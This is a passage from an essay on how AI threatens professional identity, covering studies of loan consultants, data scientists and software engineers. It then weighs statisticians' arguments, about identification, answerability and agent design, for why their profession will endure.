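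The stories covered social identities in general, including race and sex, which people can't leave the way they can leave an occupation. Statisticians may therefore change their identities more often than these writers did. But the study is a reason not to treat every reaction to AI as a defence of the self, since a statistician who asks a colleague to teach her how an agent works may just want to learn.

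Many newer studies add self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent, in some control of what they do (autonomy) and connected to others (relatedness). AI can satisfy or frustrate these needs. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni says that workers may doubt the value of their skills, feel forced to hand work to AI, or feel alienated from their team. The hospital statistician could experience all three if managers told her to use the agent and then began asking it their questions directly.

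### Data scientists and loan consultants

Data scientists build the kind of software that could replace them. To study how they cope with this, the information systems researchers Emmanuelle Vaast and Alain Pinsonneault read six years of blog posts and comments in an online community. According to Burke's *Occupational Evolution or Extinction?*, they found that data scientists knew they might be making themselves obsolete, even while employers were competing to hire them. One name for this condition is "persistent extinction", in which members of an occupation expect it to disappear but it continues to meet a need for now.

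The community also kept changing which occupation it most needed to distinguish itself from. At first this was statisticians, who were said to use centuries-old methods while data scientists programmed in R or Python, although statisticians had been using R too. Later, the bloggers compared themselves with software developers instead. An identity based on tools needs frequent revision because other occupations can adopt the same tools.

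In *Data Scientists' Identity Work*, Avnoon (2021) drew on 56 interviews with data scientists, professors and managers in Israel and found a different basis for pride. Data scientists claimed status by acquiring many kinds of skill and by bridging science and engineering. Someone who is proud of learning new things may lose less when AI takes over one of her skills. But both studies predate generative AI, which gives people in other occupations partial but usable command of many of these skills at once.

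The most detailed study of automated expertise is *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021). It draws on interviews with 39 loan consultants and 14 managers at a large German bank, and 11 people at the company that supplied the bank's AI system. Since 2017 the system had made every decision on private loans of up to $100,000. Consultants typed in the customer's details, waited a few minutes and passed on the decision. They couldn't change it or see how the system had reached it.

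Consultants who had done the job before the system arrived remembered themselves as "creative artists" and problem solvers. One had felt something like a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Many now felt demoted and saw themselves as data entry assistants. The bank had also moved front desk staff into the job, which they could not have held before. They had the same job description and tasks as the earlier consultants, but they were pleased with the job and felt promoted.

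This resembles Autor and Thompson's account of automation that removes the expert part of a job and lets less trained people enter. Their theory concerns pay, while the bank's experienced consultants complained about status and self-respect. An analyst in a marketing department might feel similarly if colleagues from sales began producing their own regressions.

The experienced consultants found several ways to protect their identity. They spent more time on savings plans and pensions, where the system did not make the decisions, and approached customers before they ran short of money. They told the interviewers that the newcomers would be helpless if the system went offline. Some also falsified data. The system usually rejected people who had recently moved to Germany, so a consultant might enter two years of residence instead of one to get an approval. The supplier could detect this and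 tolerated it in small amounts. A statistician could do something similar by rewording her instructions until an agent produced the model she would have chosen herself.

The newcomers had less of a professional identity to protect. They pointed to the system's decision when a customer objected to a rejection, and they liked being able to ask the supplier for help without revealing their ignorance to colleagues. Some admitted that, although they now had the title of consultant, they couldn't convincingly explain why the bank had refused a loan. For a statistician, giving such reasons is the last step of an analysis.

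The interviews took place two years after the system took over the decisions, and the experienced consultants may have remembered their old job as better than it was. The bank blamed its high default rate partly on their inconsistent judgement, and fewer borrowers defaulted after the change. The consultants' feeling of loss can be real even if the system makes better decisions.

### Software engineers and designers

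With a chatbot, the professional usually decides when to use AI and what to do with the answer. *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain* (Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn, 2024) studied this kind of use at a medium-sized American software company in mid-2023. The researchers collected 35 survey responses and interviewed five senior engineers and six juniors, who had at most five years' experience. The senior and junior engineers felt that different needs were under threat.

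| Need | Junior engineers | Senior engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Worked faster but feared they weren't learning | Saw little use for AI in their own work |
| Autonomy | Wanted the code to be their own | Wanted control over work they had to answer for |
| Relatedness | Thought seniors were stuck in their habits | Thought juniors used AI carelessly |

The juniors' fear about learning was reasonable, judging by Shen and Tamkin's later experiment. The seniors' confidence seems less well founded. One senior had heard since college that AI was about to arrive, and said the company didn't need "random things created". AI agents can now write, run and revise whole programs, so the seniors might answer differently today.

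Schmitt and colleagues interpret several remarks as attempts to protect an identity. For example, engineers expected AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own. One junior worried "not for myself, but for people who come after me". This may have been self-protection, but it was also a good forecast, since many firms later hired fewer juniors while keeping those they had. Researchers who treat every such remark as a defence will sometimes mislabel a correct observation about the labour market.

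With eleven interviews at one company, the study can show that juniors and seniors may experience AI differently, but not how often they do. The subtitle of the 2025 conference version, *Tensions of Occupational Identity and Patterns of Identity Protection*, describes the findings as preliminary insights. Cao, Werder and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Threats of GenAI*, also found defensive and adaptive responses among software professionals. They recommend that employers adjust how they evaluate performance. Such a change could matter to a statistician whose hospital counts her finished reports, because that measure gives her no credit for stopping a pointless study.

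For *Epistemic Flux*, Dowsett, Maiden and van Werven (2024) interviewed 56 professional designers, whose job is to solve clients' problems with original ideas. Generative AI competed with them at this work, and they felt differently about ideas that came from it. They also saw AI blurring the boundary between designers and people with no design training, much as it has let salespeople build dashboards.

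The designers' ways of coping did not fit Petriglieri's categories or those of other theories, because the designers combined responses that the theories treat as separate. Dowsett and colleagues suggest that the earlier theories look tidy partly because researchers collected much of their evidence well after the disruption, when people had had time to turn a confusing period into a clear story. A statistician in her first month with an AI agent might praise it in one meeting and disparage it in the next, without having settled on either view.

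Not everyone in these studies feels threatened. In *Generative AI and Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work*, a thesis at a Dutch university, 12 knowledge workers described how AI affected the same three needs. They often said it made them more capable, and they set clear limits on when to use it, which the loan consultants could not do.

### The core of a profession

People may also come to value parts of their work they had taken for granted. In *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work*, Butollo, Haase and colleagues found that debates about AI had helped programmers, scientists and coaches to clarify what was central to their work and to value it more. The researchers interviewed 16 experts in Germany between May 2023 and March 2024, and in December 2023 they surveyed people in the three fields who used AI every week.

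One programmer said that he spent only 30 to 40 per cent of his working time coding and the rest in meetings and on other technical tasks. Other programmers stressed that they had to understand code well enough to spot problems in it. Coaches valued trust and their ability to sense how a client was reacting.

The scientists' answers are the most relevant to analysts. They saw data analysis as creative work, not just calculation, because someone has to raise a new question, decide how to measure what it involves and interpret the results. One worried about people who simply feed data into a program that "spits out a few hypotheses about everything". They disagreed about writing, which in some natural sciences is a way of reporting finished research, while in the humanities finding the right formulation can be the research itself. The same AI tool could therefore save one researcher a chore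 and take away another's favourite part of the job. Statisticians probably differ in the same way about writing code.

It is hard to tell whether these professionals had discovered the core of their work or retreated to whatever AI did badly in 2023. If they retreated, that would be an example of positive distinctiveness, and they might have to retreat again, since Claude has already proposed clinically important research questions in Wu and colleagues' test. Clients may also value the core less than the professionals do. Butollo and colleagues report fears that "good enough" automated versions could replace better work. A hospital satisfied with an automated monthly report may not pay for the statistician's deeper understanding of the records.

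### Five ways of coping

In *GenAI and the psychology of work*, Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge list five strategies that people use when AI frustrates the three needs. Here is how the hospital statistician might use each one.

- **Direct resolution** means dealing with the cause of the threat. She learns to audit code written by agents, or persuades her managers to leave the choice of method to her.
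- **Symbolic self-completion** means displaying signs of the identity that feels insecure. She adds her chartered title to every email and fills her reports with technical terms.
- **Dissociation** means keeping away from whatever is connected with the threat. She stops calling herself a modeller and avoids meetings where colleagues demonstrate agents.
- **Escapism** means avoiding the thought of it. She reads the news while the agent runs and approves the output without looking closely.
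- **Fluid compensation** means finding self-worth in something unrelated. She puts her energy into coaching a youth football team, where nobody cares who fitted the model.

Only direct resolution changes her position at work, and that change may not last if AI agents learn to audit code too. Fluid compensation might be the healthiest choice for someone who can't influence her employer's decisions, although the employer may see it as a loss of commitment.

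Escapism could do the most damage to the hospital, because the statistician is the person most likely to notice a silent failure, and she can't do so if she has stopped reading the output. *Why Gen AI Feels So Threatening to Workers*, a 2026 article by Hermann and colleagues, reports widespread resistance and disengagement, and even covert opposition to employers' AI projects. Some employees may also hide their use of AI for fear of seeming less skilled. If a statistician presents an agent's model as her own, her colleagues won't know to check it for the mistakes that agents tend to make.

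How people use AI may affect how much they need to cope. In an experiment described by Penn State, people who used AI passively, letting it do the task, had less confidence in their own ability, felt less ownership of the work and found it less meaningful. People who worked with AI collaboratively felt about the same as those who worked alone. The passive users' confidence and sense of meaning stayed lower after they went back to working without AI. The experiment used writing tasks, so it is only a rough guide to data analysis. If the result carries over, a statistician who plans an analysis and questions the agent at each step should feel these losses less than one who only approves the finished report, though she would also save less time.

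### Identity or income

A sceptic might say that "identity threat" is a polite name for the fear of losing income. Pay and status often fall together, and a professional may prefer to talk to an interviewer about lost meaning rather than money worries. Employers might also prefer to discuss identity, because acknowledging employees' concerns, which Hermann and colleagues advise leaders to do first, costs much less than guaranteeing their salaries.

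The loan consultants' case is partial evidence against this view. Their bank was short of qualified consultants and preferred to keep even staff it no longer needed, so they had little reason to expect dismissal, yet they still described a loss of authority and self-esteem. But they may have realised that if front-desk staff could do their job, the bank would eventually have less reason to pay consultants well. The case therefore separates identity threat from fear of dismissal more clearly than from fear of lower pay.

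In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Mirbabaie, Brünker and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the causes of identity threat by surveying 303 employed people, most of them in Britain, before ChatGPT existed. Respondents rated how much AI threatened their identity and how much they expected it to affect their status, job security and other aspects of work. Each coefficient in the table is the difference in identity threat, in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on that item and alike on the others.

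| Item | Coefficient | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of status | 0.55 | No |
| Changes to work | 0.20 | No |
| Threat to job security | 0.11 | Yes |
| Loss of skills or expertise | 0.03 | Yes |
| Loss of autonomy | −0.04 | Yes |
| Loss of control | −0.09 | Yes |
| Seeing AI as part of oneself | −0.18 | No |

Loss of status was by far the strongest predictor, while fear of losing one's job added little. "Changes to work" included having more tasks and a larger area of responsibility. A statistician put in charge of several AI agents might therefore feel threatened, even though the change looks like a promotion.

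The 95 per cent range for job security in the table runs from about −0.05 to 0.27, so a modest effect is still possible. Fear of losing a job may also contribute to an expected loss of status, in which case comparing people with the same expected loss of status would hide part of that fear's effect. The questions about status included whether AI would reduce a person's "competences". That sounds a lot like loss of skill, and the overlap may explain why loss of skill seems not to matter. Everyone answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show which feeling came first. Mirbabaie and colleagues then asked six managers which causes were most relevant, and three named job security.

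The Penn State research separates loss of meaning from loss of income more clearly, because participants had no salary or career at stake in the experiment. Those who used AI passively still found the task less meaningful. But the task was only an hour or so of writing for researchers, and losing interest in that is much less serious than losing one's professional identity.

People can also fear for their income without AI threatening their professional identity. For example, federal statisticians who feared for their jobs because of budget cuts could worry about their income even if their skills were still valued.

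Nearly all these studies may understate the role of income, because most of their participants had jobs. Anne-Sophie Mayer, one of the researchers who studied the loan consultants, has also looked at radiology and recruiting. She says in LMU's *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths* that AI has mostly changed people's roles and identities in those fields rather than replacing workers. But researchers who visit a workplace meet the people who still work there. Dismissed analysts and graduates who never got a first job might talk more about money.

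A better test would start following analysts before their employer introduces AI agents, and would guarantee some of them their current salary for five years. If the fear is mainly about income, analysts with the guarantee should feel much less threatened than the others. If it is mainly about identity, the guarantee should make little difference, and analysts should feel better when they keep the parts of the work they are proud of. The results would help employers decide whether to address worries about pay or about the meaning of the work, since reassurance about one may not help with the other.

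## Statisticians' arguments about what remains of their profession

In 2026 several statisticians argued that their profession will still have a purpose when AI can do most of an analysis. Some point to abilities that AI lacks, and others to the conditions a result must meet before it supports a claim. Gorst-Rasmussen focuses on the duty to answer for that claim, and Zhu on the design of AI agents.

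Statisticians may use these arguments to defend the work, the profession or the number of jobs. In the reminder study, the work survives if somebody or something still checks whether the records support the hospital's conclusion. The profession survives if trained statisticians do the checking, and the number of jobs depends on how many of them employers need.

These statisticians are defending their own occupation, and people whose professional identity is threatened often cope by stressing what only their profession can do. Their assurances may still be right, but their concessions deserve more weight.

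### Abilities that AI lacks

In *Will the Pharmaceutical Industry Need Statisticians in an AI World?*, Harbron (2026) answers with "a resounding yes". Harbron, who works for the drug company Roche, sees AI as the latest in a long line of labour-saving tools. He lists four things that statisticians contribute: an understanding of data, an understanding of uncertainty, the rigour to describe that uncertainty precisely, and knowledge of drug development. They often need all four at once. For example, a trial might replace a walking test at the clinic with a wearable device that records patients' activity at home. Someone then has to know how much the new measure varies, whether it is biased, and how to handle days when a patient didn't wear the device.

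Hoerl and Jensen (2026), in *Why Data Quality Is the New Competitive Edge For Data Scientists*, make a similar argument for other industries. Data scientists used to stand out because they could code, and General Electric's software centre had hired 1,400 of them by 2016. Now that AI lets almost anyone code, Hoerl and Jensen think data quality is the greatest limit on AI. Ensuring quality takes more than cleaning, they argue, because an extreme value may be a typing error or the most informative record in the file, and only someone who knows how the data came about can tell which. They expect this knowledge to give data scientists job security, though they claim only that it may be beyond AI "for the time being".

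Gorst-Rasmussen, who works for the drug company Novo Nordisk, doesn't dispute anything on these lists but objects that they get shorter with each new model.

A third list shows how this can happen. Xiaoling Wu, in *Practicing Statistics in the Age of AI*, describes four limits of AI at the drug company AstraZeneca and its competitors:

- AI struggles to combine biology, doctors' observations and trial results into a rule for predicting which patients will benefit.
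- It can't reliably judge whether a statistical method developed for one type of cancer drug suits another.
- It lacks access to companies' unpublished studies.
- Privacy rules often keep it away from patients' data.

The last two limits concern access, and an employer can remove them without a better model. The American drug regulator, the FDA, has merged more than 40 internal data sources into one platform and begun connecting it to Elsa, its own AI tool. Elsa runs in a secure system and doesn't train on the data that companies submit. A drug company could similarly connect an AI system to its old trial reports. The first two limits concern judgement and may last longer, but training can already make models better at choosing statistical methods.

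Marcon, Panetta and colleagues (2026) are more confident in *Will Generative AI Replace Biostatisticians?*, written on behalf of the board of the Italian society for medical statistics. They say biostatisticians "need not fear professional displacement" and call AI's weaknesses structural, partly because a model can give different answers to the same request. But anyone can rerun the code an agent has saved and get the same result. Marcon and colleagues also acknowledge that human analysts disagree about the same data. Much of their evidence comes from a survey in late 2024 and a tutorial published in 2025, before agents were common.

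The argument that companies need statisticians because they do some work better than AI holds only while AI remains worse at that work, and it is little help in estimating how many jobs will remain. Harbron expects statisticians to spend less time on routine tasks and more on strategy, but he doesn't estimate how many of them a company will need. He also warns that scientists and managers may ask a language model instead of a statistician, so fewer people could seek statisticians' expertise even if it remains valuable.

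Hoerl and Jensen's point about data quality holds in any field, regulated or not, but often someone other than the statistician has the necessary knowledge. In the hospital, the receptionist who enters the appointments knows that her clinic logs cancellations as missed appointments. The statistician contributes by asking her about it, and an AI agent might learn to do that too.

### Conditions that computing power can't remove

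Sosa and Betancourt reject the approach of listing what machines can't do, because technical progress may make any such list outdated. They start from the warrant, the reasons and conditions that allow a result to support a claim, and divide it into ten parts. The reminder study illustrates each part.

| Part of the warrant | In the reminder study |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the hospital keep paying for reminders? |
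| Possible states of the world | Every size of effect and pattern of recording errors that is consistent with what the hospital knows |
| Design and origin of the data | Last year's bookings, from clinics that chose whether to send reminders |
| Target | The average effect on patients who received a message |
| Assumptions | Without reminders, similar patients at the two kinds of clinic would have missed equally many appointments |
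| Procedure | Linking the files and fitting the model |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error, including doubts about missing records |
| Validation | Whether the result holds at clinics left out of the analysis |
| Loss | The cost of paying for useless reminders, compared with the cost of dropping useful ones |
| Governance | Who answers for the decision and who can reverse it |

A warrant is most clearly missing when the data can't determine the target. Sosa and Betancourt call a target identified if it has the same value in any two possible states of the world that would produce the same data.

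One of their examples is a survey that uses an imperfect medical test to estimate how many people have a disease. With invented figures, suppose that 18 per cent of people test positive. The test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. If p is the prevalence, the share of people infected, then

share positive = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

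Two quite different situations fit the result.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | True positives | False positives | All positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| 20% | 90% | 100% | 18% | 0% | 18% |

Testing more people doesn't help distinguish the two situations, because the expected share of positives is exactly 18 per cent in both. A million random tests would only measure that share more precisely, to within about 0.1 percentage points.

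Sosa and Betancourt prove that no method can get this right in both situations, however much data or computing power it has. The test results follow the same distribution in both situations, so any method that relies on them must produce estimates that do too. To be right in both, those estimates would have to be almost certain, with enough data, to fall within four points of the true prevalence, which is 10 per cent in one situation and 20 per cent in the other. This is impossible because the two ranges, 6 to 14 per cent and 16 to 24 per cent, don't overlap, so the probabilities of falling in each can't add up to more than 1.

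Only something from outside these test results can settle the matter. Researchers could give the test to 500 people known to be uninfected. About 50 would test positive if the specificity is 90 per cent, and none if it is 100 per cent. Researchers could also assume a specificity and defend that assumption, or they could report a range. If the sensitivity is 90 per cent and the specificity is between 90 and 100 per cent, the prevalence is between 10 and 20 per cent.

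Missing records create the same problem in the hospital. Suppose staff recorded what happened for 80 per cent of appointments, and patients missed 10 per cent of those. The share of all appointments missed could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if patients attended all the unrecorded ones, to 28 per cent, if they attended none. Software can fill the gaps with plausible values, but its answer depends on an assumption about the missing records that the existing ones can't confirm.

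The proof applies to people as much as to AI. A statistician with only the 18 per cent figure can't work out the prevalence either, but she can recognise that the question can't be answered yet and know what information is missing. An AI agent might do this too, and could perhaps find the test's specificity in a published study within seconds.

Sosa and Betancourt concede that future AI systems may contribute to every part of the warrant, and that people without the title of statistician may do this work while some statisticians fail to. Their argument gives strong reason to think the work will still be needed, because somebody or something always has to supply the missing conditions, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a job. A doctor trained in epidemiology and using a good AI agent, for example, might establish the warrant for a hospital's study. Sosa and Betancourt's conclusion that the statistician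 "remains fundamental" goes further than their proof allows.

A better argument for statisticians' jobs is that AI creates new problems for them to solve. Standard theory often assumes that an analyst chose a method in advance and applied it once. It doesn't fully cover an analysis in which a person and an agent keep changing the question, the variables and the model after seeing results. Someone has to develop methods for measuring uncertainty in such cases, though this work is mostly for research statisticians, and AI can help with it too.

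The logic is the same in a marketing department as in a drug trial, but employers differ in how much they care about it. Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI agent which patients should get reminders, and it picks those most likely to miss an appointment. Some of them would miss it even with a reminder, so the hospital might do better to contact patients whom a reminder would sway. The hospital would waste money, perhaps without anyone noticing, whereas a drug company that made such a mistake would have to explain it to a regulator.

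Sosa and Betancourt suggest that journals and institutions encourage a short record for every important analysis. The record would state the target, the origin of the data, the assumptions, the analyses that led to the result, the role of AI and the people responsible. This could create demand for warrants outside regulated fields, although an agent could probably draft most of the record.

### Owing an account

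Gorst-Rasmussen argues that even better models won't be answerable for their choices. "A model can supply an account, but it cannot owe one," he writes. Answerability means owing an account of one's choices to someone entitled to ask for it and to reject it. An AI model can explain its choice of method, perhaps better than a statistician could. But its explanation doesn't commit it to a position, it won't be there when a regulator comes back with questions, and it loses nothing if people remember its mistakes.

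A model's objections also carry no institutional weight. A manager who dislikes a warning can rephrase the request or start a new session, and may get a different answer, as Kucharski did with his random data. A statistician who is overruled still remembers that she objected. Gorst-Rasmussen also thinks a statistician's profession gives her standing, because its technical standards are supposed to outrank her employer's wishes. In practice, a determined manager may find a more obliging statistician, so this difference between people and AI is one of degree.

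Gorst-Rasmussen's main example is a colleague who brings him an AI-written analysis and asks whether he can state its finding publicly. Gorst-Rasmussen didn't help to define the question and doesn't know how many ways the model divided the data before it found something. He can infer little from the careful wording. Caveats used to be a sign that someone had thought hard about the work, but AI can now produce them in seconds.

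The statistician could offer an informal opinion, but he would have to make clear that it is informal, because his colleague may tell others that a statistician has looked over the analysis. To take responsibility for the finding, he would have to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. He would prefer to have joined the conversation earlier, when they could have agreed who would decide what. For instance, a statistician might judge whether the analysis can safely ignore patients who drop out, and a doctor how large an effect matters to patients.

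#### Why a signature is not enough

Gorst-Rasmussen explains why an employer can't solve the problem by having a statistician sign every analysis an agent produces. The example is the common caveat that readers should interpret a subgroup analysis with care. The caveat might be there because nobody planned the subgroups in advance, there were eleven of them, and the study was too small to show whether the treatment worked differently in each. A statistician who signs the report without learning these reasons can't defend the caveat, and learning them takes much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

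If she signs anyway, she is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". She takes the blame for a decision she had no real chance to change, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

The need to have someone answer for an analysis protects statisticians' jobs only as far as employers, regulators or the public insist on it. Suppose that agents produce 50 analyses a week for a group of hospitals, and that a statistician needs four hours to reconstruct one. She can properly answer for ten in a 40-hour week, so the group needs five statisticians if it wants someone to answer for all 50. If it wants someone to answer for only the five most important, it needs half of one statistician's week.

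#### A model that is right 99 per cent of the time

Perhaps people ask for accountability only because AI is still unreliable. Nobody expects it of a well-tested thermometer. If a model were right 99 per cent of the time, a hospital could test it for a particular use and then trust it, as it would any other instrument.

Gorst-Rasmussen replies that somebody still has to define that use. The 99 per cent describes the cases in the test, and saying that a new study is similar enough to them is itself a statistical claim. If the test contained only ordinary studies, for example, the model might be right on 99 per cent of those but only 70 per cent of unusual ones. It would then make about 9 mistakes in 900 ordinary studies and 30 in 100 unusual ones. The advertised accuracy would not show that most of the errors came from a tenth of the studies.

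The statistician's responsibility would then shift from checking individual results to justifying reliance on the model. Gorst-Rasmussen admits that his definition of statistical practice fits this new role rather conveniently. The role would also require fewer people, since one team could test a model for hundreds of hospitals.

Members of the Royal Statistical Society's AI Task Force, writing in *Significance*, want to create a new profession of people who evaluate AI models before and after an organisation starts using them. They call these people "AI phronesticians", after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. The job would combine statistics, computer science, data ethics and information management, so statisticians would have to compete for it with people from other fields.

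#### Agents that approve a drug

Harbron imagines a drug company whose AI agents turn raw trial data into reports and submit them to a regulator. The regulator's own agents read the reports, send questions to the company's agents and decide whether to approve the drug. Harbron thinks this is feasible with current technology but that neither side would accept it, partly because mistakes would be almost certain.

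Gorst-Rasmussen asks what would be wrong if the agents made no mistakes. In his example, a regulator approves a drug, and someone later asks why the trial covered one group of patients and not another, or why nobody followed up a possible side effect. The agents answer instantly and correctly. But no person has to answer for those choices for this drug, because the people who set up the system made general rules long before. Gorst-Rasmussen argues that an approval has authority because people with something at stake had a chance to challenge it. He leaves open whether anyone should trust an approval made this way.

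This is hard to reconcile with Gorst-Rasmussen's reply about the 99 per cent model. There, it was enough for somebody to answer for relying on the system, and the head of the regulator could answer for relying on the agents in the same sense. He could say that a drug approval is a public decision while most analyses are only evidence, but then his strongest argument for answerability would cover only a small part of what statisticians do.

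In December 2025 the FDA made AI agents available to all its employees for multi-step tasks, with human oversight. A later version of Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, lets staff create their own agents and analyse numerical data. The agency says its experts verify all the inputs, the analysis and the use of the output. The tools will save less time than the agency hopes if these experts reconstruct each analysis, but experts who only glance at it may be in a moral crumple zone, where they are blamed for errors they had little control over.

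It is also unclear who is responsible for the system as a whole. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency's recorded uses of AI grew by 148 per cent between 2024 and 2025. By July 2026, both the agency's chief AI officer and the commissioner who had promoted the technology had left. One industry executive told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of the agency's AI work were now unclear.

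#### Outside regulated fields

Gorst-Rasmussen chose drug development because accountability is unusually explicit there. Companies name a statistician for each trial and settle their analysis plans before they learn which patients received the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) adds that AI use should reinforce the existing requirements on quality, efficacy and safety. A drug company therefore has someone who can demand an explanation and reject a poor one.

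Most analysts have no such audience. A manager may complain about a wrong sales forecast but usually can't demand to see every choice behind it. Most statisticians also have no licence to lose, so they are closer than doctors are to the unaccountable AI model. Organisations can also get by without good explanations. The German bank with automated loan decisions kept its system even though some consultants couldn't explain the refusals.

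Even where someone must be accountable for a statistical decision, that person need not be a statistician. Gorst-Rasmussen says that a doctor or an AI engineer who makes such a decision owes an explanation that they usually can't give. But a doctor could remain accountable and ask an AI model for the explanation. This would be risky now, because the doctor might not notice if the explanation was wrong. As the models improve, employers may find a doctor with an AI model good enough for much of their statistical work.

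Gorst-Rasmussen expects many employers to see statistical discipline as an obstacle and to welcome a tool that does calculations without raising objections, so he doesn't claim they will want statisticians to take responsibility for claims. He therefore wants statisticians to look for claims that will matter later, before anyone asks for their help. For example, a small exploratory study may determine the dose used throughout a drug programme, whereas statisticians have little to decide in the main analysis of a large trial because the plan is already fixed. This approach could protect the profession's influence, but it depends on colleagues inviting statisticians into early conversations.

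### Designing the questions that agents ask

Zhu proposes that statisticians build their judgement into AI agents. In his example of step counts and sleep, the wearer knows whether the watch was off on the days with few steps but may not realise that it matters. A statistician therefore has to design the agent to detect the problem and ask the wearer about it.

Zhu wants agents to ask such questions in ordinary language. A doctor may not know whether her observations are statistically independent, but she can say whether the same patient appears twice. She may not know which variables to adjust for, but she can say whether staff measured the severity of an illness before or after treatment began. If they measured it afterwards, the treatment may have changed it, and adjusting for it as if it were a pre-treatment measurement could distort the result.

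A developer can test whether an agent uses people's answers properly. Zhu describes a dataset in which the same district codes appear every year. In one test conversation, the user says each code always refers to the same place. In another, the user says officials reassigned the codes. The data are identical, but a good agent should compare districts over time only in the first conversation. It should also remember the correction later and avoid asking questions whose answers wouldn't affect the analysis.

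Zhu's review, which ran up to 22 October 2026, covered 60 data analysis systems. Only seven had documented interaction guided by statistical principles, though others may have undocumented forms of it. Zhu has built two tools, one that advises on questions of cause and effect and one that helps researchers develop statistical models, but hasn't evaluated how well they work.

This argument is strongest outside regulated fields, because Zhu's intended users include people who would never have consulted a statistician. Even under this argument, AI will do much of the work. Gorst-Rasmussen agrees that statisticians should help design such systems, and adds that where a machine can exercise their judgement, "building the thing that shrinks our role is part of the job".

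AI agents may reduce the number of jobs for statisticians. Suppose that 200 hospital statisticians each spend one day a week clarifying colleagues' questions, and that an agent halves this time. That would save 100 working days a week, or 20 full-time posts. If ten statisticians could build and maintain the agent, hospitals would need ten fewer statisticians unless they asked for more studies. The loss would be smaller if most of the agent's users had never had access to a statistician.

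Statisticians are also not the only people who can do this design work, and coding agents make such tools easier for anyone to build. AI companies could train their general models to ask good questions, although this is harder than training them to write code because questions are difficult to grade. If they succeed, employers may have little need for specialist tools or for the statisticians who maintain them.
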